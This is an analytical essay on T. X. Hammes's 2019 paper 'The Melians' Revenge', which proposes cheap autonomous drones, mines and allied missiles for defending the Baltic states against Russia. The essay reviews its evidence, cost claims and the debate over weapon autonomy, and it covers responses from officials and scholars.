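# T. X. Hammes's "The Melians' Revenge": Cheap Autonomous Weapons and the Defence of Small States

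## The Melian Dialogue and the problem of defending the Baltic states

*The Melians' Revenge* is a short policy paper by T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, on how small countries next to Russia could defend themselves. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published it in June 2019. It focuses on the frontline states, the NATO members nearest Russia, chiefly Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Hammes argued that they cannot match the Russian army or count on allies arriving in time, but that cheap autonomous drones, improvised mines and missiles, largely operated by local reservists, could still make these countries too painful to invade. He compared this plan to a porcupine's defence against a bear. The title refers to the Melian Dialogue, a much older story about a small state and a large one.

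### The siege of Melos

In 416 BC Athens ruled a naval empire and was in a long contest with Sparta. Melos, a small Aegean island, was a Spartan colony that had refused to join the empire. According to Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, the Melians stayed neutral at first and turned openly hostile after the Athenians plundered their land. Athens then sent 38 ships, some from its allies, with about 3,400 soldiers. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders. Historians call Thucydides' account of those talks the Melian Dialogue.

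The Athenian envoys wanted the Melians to become tribute-paying allies and keep their land in return. They refused to discuss whether this was just, saying that justice is a question only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians offered to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The envoys rejected this because Athens's subjects would see its tolerance of a free island as weakness.

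Much of the remaining argument is about whether anyone would come to help. The Melians trusted in the gods, in the luck of war and in Sparta, which they thought would be ashamed to abandon its own colonists. They added that Sparta had an interest in coming, since its other friends would lose confidence in a power that betrayed its kin. The Athenians answered that the Spartans tended to regard whatever suited them as honourable. They said that allies look for superior strength before they commit themselves, and that Sparta was unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea.

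The Melians refused to surrender their seven-hundred-year-old city. The Athenians walled it in and left a force to besiege it. Twice the Melians captured part of the siege lines, and the first time they brought in food. Then reinforcements came from Athens, there was treachery inside the city, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent five hundred colonists to live there. Thucydides mentions no Spartan attempt at rescue. The Spartans marched against Argos that winter but went home when the sacrifices at the frontier were unfavourable.

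Hammes uses the story only in his opening, where he quotes the line about the strong and the weak and suggests that new technology may be changing that rule. He never mentions Sparta, the distant ally the Melians hoped would save them. Yet that failed hope fits his subject at least as closely as the famous line does, because much of his case for a new kind of defence is that distant help will come late or not at all. The comparison is imperfect because the frontline states have a treaty and some allied troops already on their soil, while the Melians could appeal only to kinship, shame and self-interest.

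### Where the paper came from

Hammes spent thirty years in the Marine Corps. He commanded an infantry battalion, an intelligence battalion and a unit that responds to chemical and biological incidents, and he took part in operations in Somalia and Iraq. He has a doctorate in modern history from Oxford and joined the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, in June 2009.

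Hammes had made much of this argument before the Atlantic Council published it. He wrote about small, smart and cheap weapons for the Cato Institute in January 2016. *Defending Europe*, published in the *Scandinavian Journal of Military Studies* in March 2019, made much the same case, with doubtful allies, retrained reservists, inexpensive weapons, and long-range missiles from other NATO members. Its abstract is a little bolder than the later paper, proposing a defence that could, if necessary, defeat a Russian invasion. The Atlantic Council paper concedes that a bear can certainly eat a porcupine, and relies instead on deterring Russia from attacking.

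Kenneth McKenzie, another Marine at the same institute as Hammes, had used almost the same title nineteen years earlier. *The Revenge of the Melians* (McKenzie, 2000), which he wrote for Pentagon planners while a lieutenant colonel, cast the United States as Athens. Its Melians were America's weaker enemies, hostile states and armed groups that could not win an open battle and would turn to terrorism, attacks on computer networks, or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In Hammes's version, the Melians are American allies and the strong power is Russia. Hammes recommends the kind of asymmetric resistance that McKenzie wanted to guard against, though he does not cite the earlier paper.

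McKenzie's reasoning applies surprisingly well to the Baltic states. He thought the Melians might have survived if they had been able to make attacking their island more damaging for Athens, which is the idea behind the porcupine defence. But he added that this works best when the stronger side has little at stake. The United States drew down its forces in Somalia after 18 Americans died in Mogadishu in 1993, but after Pearl Harbor it fought until Japan surrendered unconditionally. The damage needed to stop an attacker therefore depends on how much he wants what he is fighting for. Hammes writes that a rational aggressor will hold back if he cannot succeed or knows he will lose more than he gains, but Hammes does not estimate what the Baltic states are worth to Moscow.

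### Why the Baltic states are hard to defend

The first difficulty in defending the Baltic states is the short distance an invader has to cover. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Shlapak and Johnson put the drive from the Russian border at about 200 kilometres to Tallinn and between 210 and 275 kilometres to Riga. Defenders with so little territory cannot retreat to gain time.

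The Baltic states' allies have further to travel than Russian forces do. Riga is about 325 kilometres from the Polish border in a straight line, and Tallinn is almost 600. The route passes through a corridor 110 to 150 kilometres wide between Belarus and Kaliningrad, a detached piece of Russia on the Baltic coast. Russian forces could shell the corridor or attack it from both sides. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that the quickest American tank battalion, using equipment stored in Germany, would need a week to ten days to arrive, and that armoured units from the United States would need several weeks at best. Hammes adds that the roads and railways through Poland into the Baltic states cannot bear the weight of tanks.

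Russia could thus hold the territory before NATO arrived in strength. Hammes adds that Russia could then threaten to use nuclear weapons to keep it, a manoeuvre known as "escalate to de-escalate". Shlapak and Johnson explained that the threat might gain force if Moscow quickly annexed the territory, as it had annexed Crimea, because it could then treat a NATO counterattack as an invasion of Russia. The allies would have to choose between a bloody and risky counteroffensive, a nuclear threat of their own, and accepting the loss at least for a time.

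Hammes concentrates on preventing an invasion because every choice after one is bad. Deterrence by denial convinces an attacker that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with losses greater than its gains. The small NATO battle groups in the region in 2019 could deny Russia very little. Their deterrent value depended on Russia's leader believing that the allies would later fight to drive the Russians out. Hammes wants to combine denial and punishment. He also wants the frontline states to display their weapons, because an enemy must know about a defence to be deterred by it.

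### The evidence for the danger

Hammes's best evidence that the Baltic states could fall quickly is a series of wargames that RAND ran between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015. Analysts, officers and defence officials played both sides on a map, moving battalions and air squadrons under rules that decided the outcome of each clash. Shlapak and Johnson counted 22 Russian ground combat battalions against NATO's 12. Seven of the 12 were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units, and NATO had no battle tanks in the field. In repeated games, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga, Tallinn or both within 36 to 60 hours.

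The players then tried stronger defences. Shlapak and Johnson concluded that about seven brigades of a few thousand soldiers each "could suffice" to prevent a rapid defeat. Three would have to be heavily armoured, and all seven would need air power and artillery and have to be ready when the fighting began. Even that force could not hold out indefinitely. Hammes writes that preventing a quick defeat "would require" such a force, which is a slightly firmer claim than the original.

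A wargame is organised expert judgement, and other experts disputed this one. In 2016 the analyst Michael Kofman questioned in the online magazine War on the Rocks whether anyone understood what a Baltic war would look like and whether NATO could achieve denial there at all. Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues replied that June with *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016).

Hammes also departs from the RAND study on warning time and on whether governments will pay for the forces required. Shlapak and Johnson assumed about a week of warning, enough to fly in light infantry. Hammes assumes almost none, so more of the seven brigades would have to be based in the region permanently. Shlapak and Johnson also thought the remedy affordable, putting the yearly cost of three American armoured brigades and their supporting units at roughly $2.7 billion, against combined NATO defence spending of more than $1 trillion.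 Hammes does not dispute the sum, but he doubts that European governments will pay for conventional forces on that scale, or that Washington will keep making up the difference. For the same reason, he called the proposals in *Permanent Deterrence*, a 2018 Atlantic Council paper that urged a larger American presence, militarily solid but perhaps politically impossible.

Hammes lists shortages to show how little the allies could send. In 2017 Germany had 29 combat-ready aircraft and 95 working Leopard 2 tanks, out of a fleet that Shlapak and Johnson had put at around 250. At the end of that year it had no working submarines or transport aircraft. Britain could deploy a single brigade. Hammes took these numbers from news outlets, including *Business Insider* and the *Daily Mail*, and they describe one bad moment. The response time of NATO's quickest reaction force is stronger evidence. Its first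 units would start to move 48 hours after receiving the order, and in some of the RAND games Russian troops had already reached the outskirts of a capital by then.

### The polls

Hammes claims that majorities in most NATO countries are unwilling to fight for the alliance or even for themselves. He bases this on two 2015 polls and misreports both.

He credits the first to Carnegie Europe, but his endnote leads to the Pew Research Center, which published the results in *NATO Publics Blame Russia for Ukrainian Crisis* (Simmons, Stokes and Poushter, 2015). Pew asked people whether their country should use military force if Russia got into a serious conflict with a neighbour that was a NATO ally. Hammes correctly gives the median in favour as 48 percent but omits the 42 percent against. He calls the British the most positive, at 49 percent, although support was higher among Americans (56 percent)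 and Canadians (53 percent). The sample of 11,116 that he assigns to eight NATO countries also includes Russians and Ukrainians. Of the eight, only Germany, France and Italy had at least half the public opposed to using force. The results show a divided alliance, which is worrying for Estonia, but they don't show the majorities Hammes describes.

The second poll asked people whether they would fight for their own country. Hammes reports that only 25 percent of Europeans said yes. WIN/Gallup International's *Three in Five Willing to Fight for Their Country* gives that figure for Western Europe alone and 54 percent for Eastern Europe. It also gives 18 percent for Germany, not the 13 percent Hammes reports. Using the Western figure for all of Europe weakens his own argument, because his plan relies on Baltic and Polish reservists, and the poll found people in that part of Europe much readier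 to fight than the Western allies whose help he doubts.

Later surveys show the same gap. In late 2023 Gallup International found that 32 percent of EU citizens were willing to fight. The country results published by Novus (2024) were 23 percent for Germany and 33 percent for Britain. In September and October 2025 a poll for Riga Stradins University asked the question in every NATO country. The table compares its results, taken from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Would You Fight For Your Country?* (2026), with those Hammes used. Different pollsters conducted the two surveys, so small changes mean little.

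| Country | Willing to fight, late 2014 (WIN/Gallup International) | Willing to fight, autumn 2025 (Foreign Policy Research Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 74% | 64% |
| Lithuania | no figure | 52% |
| Poland | 47% | 49% |
| Estonia | no figure | 45% |
| Latvia | 41% | 37% |
| United States | 44% | 37% |
| Germany | 18% | 27% |
| Italy | 20% | 25% |

Latvia is the difficult case for a defence that depends on local volunteers and reservists. The institute notes that Russian-speakers there and in Estonia have traditionally lowered the average stated willingness to defend the country. It also warns that people in a real crisis may not do what they told pollsters they would, and that their behaviour would also depend on how fast the war moved and what allies did.

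Rosenbach, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Threats to NATO's Eastern Flank*, still rated the Baltic states NATO's most exposed members by many measures, and still thought them hard to reinforce once a large war had begun. European governments had raised defence spending, but much of it went on personnel, and American support was less certain than in 2019. Rosenbach and colleagues also judged the full-scale offensive that Hammes planned for much less likely than a limited one, in which unmarked troops and drones might seize a symbolic place such as the Estonian border city of Narva before NATO could agree on what had happened.

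### Six assumptions

Hammes states six assumptions before he makes his proposal:

1. The war will begin from a standing start, with very little warning.
2. NATO's forces will not be much larger than they were in 2019.
3. NATO members will go on disagreeing about whether Russia or mass migration is the greater danger.
4. NATO will keep only "tripwire" forces in the frontline states, too weak to stop an invasion but certain to be caught up in it.
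5. Reservists cannot reach the standard of regular soldiers, mainly for lack of training time.
6. The frontline states know that some allies will not respond.

From these points Hammes concludes that a conventional defence is nearly impossible. His conclusion depends mostly on the first and fourth. If warning is short and there are few troops on the spot, the Baltic states will fall before help arrives, however willing their allies are to send it. The conclusion would be weaker if several armoured brigades were already in place, or if there were enough warning to bring them up, because the RAND remedy would then be available again. The second and third points explain why Hammes does not expect governments to choose that remedy. They are political forecasts, and governments can prove them wrong by spending more. The fifth rules out turning reservists into ordinary infantry who could meet tanks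 head-on, so he looks for weapons that part-time soldiers can learn to use quickly.

The sixth assumption rules out losing the territory and waiting for NATO to win it back. Hammes supports it with the polls and with Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which each member takes "such action as it deems necessary". The article commits every member to assist an ally under attack and lets it choose the means, so Hammes goes too far when he reads it as obliging members only to think about what they might do. But a government could meet the obligation with very little help. Hammes also does not apply the assumption fully, because his plan still needs cruise missiles and long-range drones from whichever allies do respond.

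## The proposal: cheap weapons, local reservists and allied missiles

Hammes thought that by 2019 five technologies had put the weapons for a porcupine defence within reach of small countries: small warheads, 3D printing, drones, task-specific AI and commercial satellites. He added two older weapons, cruise missiles and improvised mines.

### The weapons

A small drone cannot carry much, so Hammes would aim it at things that already contain fuel or explosives. He lists ammunition stores, fuel trucks, rocket launchers and parked aircraft, and notes that drones had recently blown up ammunition dumps in Ukraine. Tanks cannot go far without supplies, so destroying their supply trucks could stall an armoured column.

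Hammes's best example of a cheap drone comes from Poland, whose defence ministry announced in December 2016 that the army would buy a thousand attack drones a year at about $7,000 each, or about $7 million a year. The two models had ranges of 10 and 20 kilometres. Hammes writes that the Polish army was "already fielding large numbers" of cheap drones, but his endnotes cite reports of planned purchases. Both models needed a remote pilot. Because Russian forces could jam the link between drone and pilot, Hammes wants the successors to be autonomous, able to find a target without a continuous link to an operator.

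Other drones fly much further. The Harop, an Israeli attack drone, has a range of about 970 kilometres, and one commercial surveillance model can fly 2,400 kilometres. Hammes compares them with the F-35A, an American fighter with a range of about 1,100 kilometres. The drones also don't need runways, so an enemy cannot ground them by bombing airfields.

An autonomous drone has to reach the right area and recognise the right target there. Hammes relies on task-specific AI for both jobs, his term for software that does one thing well without general intelligence. The Harpy, the Harop's predecessor, could already do both. His evidence that cheap drones can do the same is weaker. He cites commercial models that follow an athlete along forest trails, but keeping sight of one person is easier than picking a Russian fuel truck out of other traffic. In a later book chapter, *Key Technologies and the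 Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, Hammes (2020) conceded that autonomous weapons would cope better with conventional wars than with irregular ones, where someone has to judge what people intend. That difficulty would arise if unmarked troops seized a border town.

Commercial satellites would help find distant targets. The company Planet was already photographing the whole Earth once a day. That is slow for a Baltic war. In the RAND wargames, there would have been time for two or three pictures at most. Hammes expected companies to sell images in near real time before long.

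### Ten thousand drone bodies a day

Hammes claims that 100 modern 3D printers could make 10,000 drone bodies a day, and that 1,000 printers could make 100,000. His endnote cites his own talk at an Australian air force conference in March 2018, transcribed in the Air Power Development Centre's *Air Power in a Disruptive World* (2019). The number is his own estimate, and no factory had produced drones at that rate.

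Hammes started from a small aircraft that engineers at the University of Virginia printed in 2014. He gives the printing time as 31 hours in the Atlantic Council paper and 28 hours in *Melians' Revenge*, a shorter version published the same month on the American defence news site Defense One. At those speeds one printer makes 0.77 to 0.86 of a body a day. Newer machines from the company Carbon were 100 times faster, so a hundred of them would make roughly 7,700 to 8,600 bodies a day. Hammes reaches 10,000 by rounding the original printing time down to one day. In the talk he said the newer machines were 100 to 200 times faster, and at the upper end the daily total would pass 15,000, so his rounding does not matter much.

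A more important problem is that the figure covers only the drones' bodies. A plant that printed 10,000 a day would also need 10,000 motors, sets of batteries, guidance computers and warheads every day. In 2020 Hammes acknowledged that assembly and shipping had become the limiting steps, and thought robots could do both, but he did not say where the parts would come from. At the rate Poland planned to buy drones, it would also take ten years to buy 10,000.

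The claim grew as people repeated it. Hammes had told his Australian audience what a plant owned by the delivery company UPS could make if it had Carbon's printers. Two months later, *Are we preparing to fight the wrong war?* (The Strategist, 2018) reported that UPS was planning a factory to produce up to 100,000 drones a day. Hammes wrote "drone bodies" in the Atlantic Council paper but "drones" in the Defense One version.

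The 2014 aircraft was also far from being a weapon. According to Gizmodo's *The Razor UAV Only Costs $800 to Print*, it could carry about 700 grams of surveillance equipment for up to 45 minutes and follow a course by GPS. It did not look for targets. Hammes gives its cost as $800, but that covered only the printed parts. The tablet and other support equipment brought the total to $2,500. David Sheffler, the lecturer behind the project, told the University of Virginia that printing suited prototypes and short production runs but would have to become faster to compete with ordinary manufacturing for quantities in the thousands. Carbon's machines may have solved that problem, but Hammes does not show that anyone had used them to make this aircraft.

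### Fifty drones for one fighter

Hammes suggests that allies further from Russia could buy fifty Valkyries at $2 million each instead of one $100 million fighter. The Valkyrie, a jet drone made by the American company Kratos, carries two small bombs or two air-to-air missiles about 2,400 kilometres, and could fly twice as far on a one-way mission. It first flew in March 2019, three months before the paper came out.

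The $2 million price was an offer from the manufacturer, Kratos, conditional on an order for 100 drones. Hammes mentioned this in his Air Power Development Centre talk and said the price might rise to $3 million, but he left both points out of the paper. Kratos had said only that it "hoped" to bring the price down to around $2 million, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*. By 2026 Hammes was using the $3 million figure in the slides of the National Defense University's *The Changing Character of Warfare*. At that price, the money for the fighter would buy 33 drones instead of 50.

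Even that estimate may be generous. Trevithick (2026), in *USMC XQ-58 Valkyrie Development Makes Leap Forward With New Contract*, described the drone as still in development, with a new contract of about $231.5 million to equip it for the US Marine Corps. A headline on the same site, TWZ, gives a price of $6 million to $8 million each, which would reduce the trade to 12 to 16 drones per fighter.

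Hammes can fairly argue that purchase prices understate his case, because a fighter also needs pilots, maintenance crews and a defended airfield. But his 2026 slides overstate the comparison when they equate the lifetime cost of one F-35A with 700 Valkyries. The same slides put that lifetime cost at $855 million, which would buy 285. He gets to 700 by using $2.1 billion, his estimate of what it costs to be sure of having one working F-35A, while assuming that every drone works and costs nothing to run. Unlike a drone on a one-way mission, a fighter can also fly again the next day. The trade makes most sense if Russian missiles would destroy the fighter on the ground, as Hammes expects.

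### The porcupine defence

Engineers would begin in peacetime by surveying the routes an invader might take, finding the choke points and building obstacles to steer vehicles towards them. Hammes wants reservists to help, because they know how rain, thaw and frost affect the ground near their homes.

When mobilised, the same reservists would lay mines at the choke points and bring up containers of drones to cover them. They would watch from a distance and attack when Russian vehicles arrived. Regular troops would train the reservists beforehand and, in a war, join the NATO units already in the country to counterattack wherever the Russians broke through.

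Hammes proposes that the frontline states hold a joint exercise once a year to make the defence visible to Moscow. They would launch large numbers of autonomous drones, and at least one country would set off a very large mine. Russian observers would see that the drones gave off no radio signals after launch. In the Defense One version, he adds cruise missiles to the display.

The allies would fire missiles from their existing positions. Land-attack cruise missiles with a range of about 2,400 kilometres could support the defenders at once and hit Russian airfields, and anti-ship missiles could reach any surface ship in the Baltic. Hammes fears Russian nuclear threats but does not consider how Moscow would respond to missiles hitting its airfields in the first hours of a war.

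Hammes also wants the United States to lead the move away from small numbers of very expensive weapons, since allies tend to buy what Washington buys. He expects drones to follow the path of the aircraft carrier, which began as a scout for battleships, became their partner and finally replaced them. In the meantime, he endorses the extra American deployments that *Permanent Deterrence* recommended, despite his doubts about the politics.

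In the Atlantic Council paper, the drones first attack Russian forces entering the prepared zones, while in the Defense One article thousands of them might first hunt supply trucks and artillery on the Russian side of the border. Striking across the border would do more to disrupt an invasion, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous, because a government that launched too soon would have attacked Russia. The Defense One article also adds that if deterrence fails, the aim is to hold out until NATO forces arrive.

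### Cost, speed and logistics

Hammes says that NATO could afford all this at its existing level of spending, but he gives no total. The weapons themselves look affordable. The $2.7 billion a year that RAND estimated for three American armoured brigades would buy about 385,000 drones at the Polish price. More capable models can cost much more. Hammes later put the American Switchblade, a small attack drone with a range of about 10 kilometres, at $15,000, more than twice the Polish price. Training, storage and replacing old stock would cost extra, and he prices none of them.

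NATO asks its members to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. Hammes also objects that this target measures spending rather than the defence it buys. He thinks a cheaper defence against Russia would ease American pressure on Europe and leave southern members more to spend on migration, which worries them more than Russia does.

Hammes's argument about logistics is stronger. The roads and railways that cannot bear tanks already carry large numbers of shipping containers, and a container can hold drones or missiles. Russia could not destroy every container in a country before an attack. Long-range missiles do not need to move towards the front.

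Speed is harder to judge. Hammes argues plausibly that reservists can learn to use mines and drones sooner than a country can raise infantry able to fight tanks. He also says that they could prepare the choke points before Russian forces crossed the border, which is difficult to reconcile with his assumption that the war will begin with almost no warning. Reservists might need only hours to prepare, but Hammes doesn't say how many, and he cites no exercise in which a unit has tried to do so.

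### How much the weapons decide for themselves

The drones in this plan are more autonomous than the mines. A drone might receive its instructions before launch and then select a target, with no link for calling it back. A reservist would decide when to fire the mines, so they are not "smart mines", which use sensors to choose their own targets, as some American sea mines do.

Hammes does not settle whether drones should have a recall link, and he expects armies to use some with one and some without. A link would make the drone more complicated and easier to interfere with. He thinks commanders can do without it if they treat drones like other guided munitions, many of which also cannot be recalled.

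He made that argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (The National Interest, 2018), which also appears on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Human Rights Watch had classified robotic weapons by whether a person orders each attack ("in the loop"), can override it ("on the loop") or does neither ("out of the loop"). Hammes rejects the last label and proposes "human-starts-the-loop", because people still decide what the weapon may attack and switch it on. Armed forces had long accepted such weapons. In 1979 the United States introduced a mine that released a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine, and warships have automatic defences because a crew would react too slowly to incoming missiles.

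The argument from speed does not apply to most of the targets in the porcupine defence. In the text on The Cove, Hammes says that where operators have minutes or hours to decide, human approval is the only acceptable system. A drone looking for fuel trucks rarely has to react to an incoming missile. The reason to operate it without a communications link is that the link can be jammed. For that case, Hammes says mainly that planners must think carefully about how much sensor evidence a weapon needs before it attacks. He does not explain how a drone would tell military trucks from those of fleeing civilians. The title of *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice* (2023) suggests that his view has since hardened.

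### If Russia builds the same weapons

Russia can make cheap drones too, and it has far more money and industry than the Baltic states. Hammes answers that if both sides had many drones, neither could move freely. Sensors can find anything that moves, gives off heat or sends radio signals, and weapons can then hit it. This favours the defender, who can wait under cover while the attacker has to move. A stalemate would suit NATO because it only needs to hold its ground.

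The result would be defence dominance, in which attacking costs so much more than defending that armies can rarely advance. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) compared this to the trench warfare of the First World War. He expected defence dominance to make wars less likely, citing the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued that leaders start more wars when they think conquest is easy.

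The reasoning is sound for a defender who is already in place, but Hammes's defenders would have to move. The reservists have to bring mines and containers to the choke points in the first hours, and the regular troops have to counterattack. Both would create signatures that Russian drones could detect just as easily.

A stalemate also favours whichever side holds the ground when it begins. If Russian troops took a border city at the start of a war, NATO would have to attack to retake it and would suffer the heavier losses. Hammes recognises that striking first can bring an advantage, but he expects it to fade as the attack loses strength. The Baltic states are so small that even a temporary advantage might be enough for Russia to take the ground it wanted.

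Russia could also do great damage without advancing. In 2020 Hammes wrote that large military bases were an exception to defence dominance because they are easy to find and cannot move. He notes another exception in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, where Azerbaijan attacked successfully with modern weapons against Armenian forces that relied on older ones. The technology therefore does not guarantee defence dominance, which depends on how well the defender has prepared.

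Hammes's confidence in the claim has varied since. He turned it into a question in a later chapter, *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?*, and the abstract of *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* places the truth "somewhere between the two extremes". In the 2026 slides from the National Defense University, he is again firm that the defence is "dominant" on land, because attackers must "move and converge", but he calls the position at sea mixed.

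### From the Baltic to small states in general

In 2019 Hammes thought the porcupine defence suited north-eastern Europe best, because the opponents are close together and local reservists could mobilise quickly on ground they know. He wrote that deterring China would need a somewhat different plan. He extended the case to small states everywhere in *Defence Dominance* (2021), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

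The Baltic plan relies mainly on reservists and allies, but this version leaves them out. A small state would instead buy long-range autonomous weapons and commercial satellite data, and hide its launchers among ordinary trucks and containers. It could create a navy by putting missiles on merchant ships. By then, Hammes could cite better satellites, including radar satellites that produce images through cloud and at night. He expected another company's satellites to pass over a target every 20 minutes by mid-2022, locating radio transmitters to within 3 kilometres.

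Hammes concludes in the RSIS commentary that large powers will hold back if they know they will suffer significant damage. He names no state, gives no budget and does not say how much damage would be enough. The satellite companies might refuse to sell to a country at war, or might sell to its enemy as well. Hammes counts it as an advantage that an attacker would struggle to tell a launcher hidden in civilian traffic from an ordinary truck, but the attacker might respond by destroying both.

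## How officials, officers and scholars responded

### The launch panel

The Atlantic Council launched the paper on 27 June 2019 with a panel discussion at its headquarters. According to the Council's summary of the event, *Baltic Porcupine*, Hammes told the audience that Russian leaders were confident of mobilising in two days, while NATO forces would need three to four months to deploy to the region. He thought the Baltic states could mobilise in hours under his plan. His figure for NATO is far longer than the week to ten days RAND allowed for the first American tank battalion. It makes more sense as the time needed to assemble an army that could retake lost ground.

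Rolands Heniņš, the defence counsellor at the Latvian embassy in the United States, found Hammes's idea relevant to Latvian policy because "its main aim is deterrence and not offense". Cost also mattered to him. Latvia had reached NATO's 2 percent spending target, but its economy was roughly a hundredth the size of Germany's, so the same percentage bought far less. He saw printed drones as a way to strengthen the country's defences while it waited for its allies. Hammes had also planned for the possibility that allies would never come, which a Latvian diplomat had good reason not to raise in public. Heniņš did not commit his government to buying anything.

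Kathleen McInnis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, said that the allies would also have to improve their readiness, and asked how the plan fitted into NATO's dispute over sharing costs. Hammes's criticism of the 2 percent target only partly answers her question. Under that target, a country that found a cheap and effective defence would look like a worse ally than one that spent more on less useful weapons. The plan also divides the danger unequally, because Baltic reservists would fight at the roadside while allies further west fired missiles from home. But those missiles, unlike an armoured division, could help on the first day of a war.

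Richard Hooker, a professor at the National Defense University, where Hammes also worked, made the sharpest objection. He accepted that the plan might deter Russia to some extent, but thought Russia too powerful for drones and small warheads to stop. In the paper, Hammes answered this kind of objection with the image of a porcupine: "Any bear can eat a porcupine, but they don't."

Both men could be right, because Hooker was talking about fighting a war that had already begun and Hammes about deterring one. But a bear leaves a porcupine alone because it can eat something else, so the comparison fails if Moscow wants the Baltic states in particular. Hooker's objection then matters most, because the defenders would have to fight the war that their weapons had failed to prevent. The plan includes cruise missiles and regular troops as well as drones, so Hooker somewhat understated it, though most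 of the missiles would have to come from doubtful allies.

### Why the Scandinavian states hesitated

If cheap autonomous weapons help small states against large ones, small states should want them. Magnus Petersson, a historian at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, examined that expectation in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, citing Hammes's paper twice. He compared whether Denmark, Norway and Sweden were each able and willing to bring lethal autonomous weapons into their forces. His sources, which ran to the spring of 2020, included parliamentary exchanges, official plans, research reports and newspaper debates.

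Petersson was surprised to find Denmark, Norway and Sweden ambivalent. They were investing significant sums in military uses of the new technologies but had said little in public about how the weapons would help them fight. Politicians and commentators mostly discussed law and ethics. In January 2019, for example, the Danish defence minister called for global rules against "killer robots", and a month later his ministry publicised a meeting between the armed forces and the Danish drone industry. Green members of the Swedish parliament proposed a ban. Norwegian technologists launched a petition against autonomous weapons the month Hammes's paper came out, while Norway's defence research institute was studying how uncrewed vessels could clear mines.

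These findings suggest that a small state may not adopt autonomous weapons just because they suit its position. They are less relevant to Estonia or Latvia, because Copenhagen, Oslo and Stockholm are all much further from the Russian army than Tallinn is, and a government that feels safer can give more weight to its ethical doubts. Petersson also used public sources, which would not reveal secret military plans.

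The Scandinavian position has since changed. In a 2025 thesis at Central European University, Patrick Steindl used official documents and expert interviews to study Norway, Sweden and Finland after February 2022. He found that all three were adapting their forces to uncrewed systems. But many uncrewed systems still have a remote pilot, so a country can buy thousands without settling the question that divided the politicians Petersson wrote about.

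### Sweden's warning about military revolutions

A small country can also hesitate for purely military reasons. In *Are New and Emerging Technologies Game-Changers for Smaller Powers?*, Claesson and Carlander (2021) make a case for gradual adoption. They do not mention Hammes, but their approach is an alternative to his proposal. Lieutenant General Michael Claesson was then the Swedish armed forces' chief of joint operations, and Zebulon Carlander was a security policy specialist and a squad leader in the army reserves.

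They accepted that new weapons mattered, and opened with the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's Turkish-made drones destroyed many Armenian armoured vehicles. But they worried that a government that believes in a military revolution may scrap its current forces before the new ones exist.

After the Cold War, Sweden's leaders thought they had a "strategic timeout" in which to get rid of the old and experiment with the new. Defence bills in 1996, 2000 and 2001 cut the forces meant to defend Swedish territory, and the 2004 bill completely redesigned them. Part of the justification was "network-centric defence", a concept based partly on American studies of a coming revolution in military affairs. Claesson and Carlander write that the promised capabilities never materialised, but politicians kept using the concept to justify further cuts.

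Sweden's military rebuilding was slow and expensive. It brought back conscription in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. Its defence budget rose from about $4 billion in 2015 to $6 billion in 2021, with $9 billion planned for 2025. The government was also re-establishing regiments and planned to increase personnel from about 55,000 to 90,000 in under ten years.

Claesson and Carlander therefore want small states to add new technology to the equipment they already have, learn from it, and set in advance when they will decide whether to make a larger change. They would start with technology such as AI that helps commanders make decisions, or small satellites that extend what the armed forces can see. They also want leaders to have the courage to cancel big projects that will soon be obsolete, which could apply equally to an expensive fighter or an experimental drone.

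Sweden's experience is less of a warning to the Baltic states than to their richer allies. Hammes does not ask Estonia or Latvia to disband anything, and in 2019 neither had a large armoured force to give up. But he does suggest that richer allies buy Valkyrie drones instead of fighters. An air force that cancelled its fighters and then waited years for the drones, which were still in development in 2026, would repeat Sweden's mistake.

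Gradual adoption can leave a country unprepared if war comes early. After ten years of trials, it may have well-tested drones but too few of them to stop an attacker. Claesson and Carlander recognise that excessive caution can make a force irrelevant, but they do not say how a government should judge when it has tested enough. That question matters a great deal for Hammes's plan, which needs large stocks before a war starts.

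### Does cheap technology favour the weaker side?

Both positions assume that a small state can gain something from autonomous weapons that its larger enemy cannot simply match. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?*, a 2024 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, challenges that assumption and names Hammes among the scholars who hold it. The article is mainly about insurgents. It begins with an imagined American campaign in the Middle East in 2035 and asks which side autonomous drones would help. Some of its questions also apply to wars between states, but the answers can differ.

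One question is whether the weapons have diminishing returns. A rich country can buy more drones than a poor one, so the poor country gains ground only if each extra drone adds less than the one before. The article raises the question of whether 20 autonomous drones would be at least ten times as valuable as one in a firefight. If, for illustration, a force's value grew with the square root of its numbers, an army with 100 times as many drones as its enemy would have only a tenfold advantage, rather than the hundredfold advantage it would have if value grew in direct proportion to numbers. Nuclear weapons show very steep diminishing returns, since even a small arsenal can deter a much larger one, but drones are unlikely to be such an extreme case, according to the article.

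Hammes's argument that Russia could not win by building more drones than the Baltic states depends on diminishing returns, but his enthusiasm for making tens of thousands a day suggests that more drones will always help. Both could be true if additional drones helped a lot until the defenders had enough to cover every main road, and little after that. Hammes does not estimate how many drones that would take.

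Insurgents have serious difficulty getting parts because they have to smuggle them or make them in secret. The article criticises Hammes for repeatedly insisting that 3D printing could meet their needs. It considers it premature to claim that they could make thousands of drones a day, especially with parts good enough to resist countermeasures. Estonia, by contrast, could order motors and batteries openly and store them in peacetime, though it would still have to pay for them and replace them as they aged.

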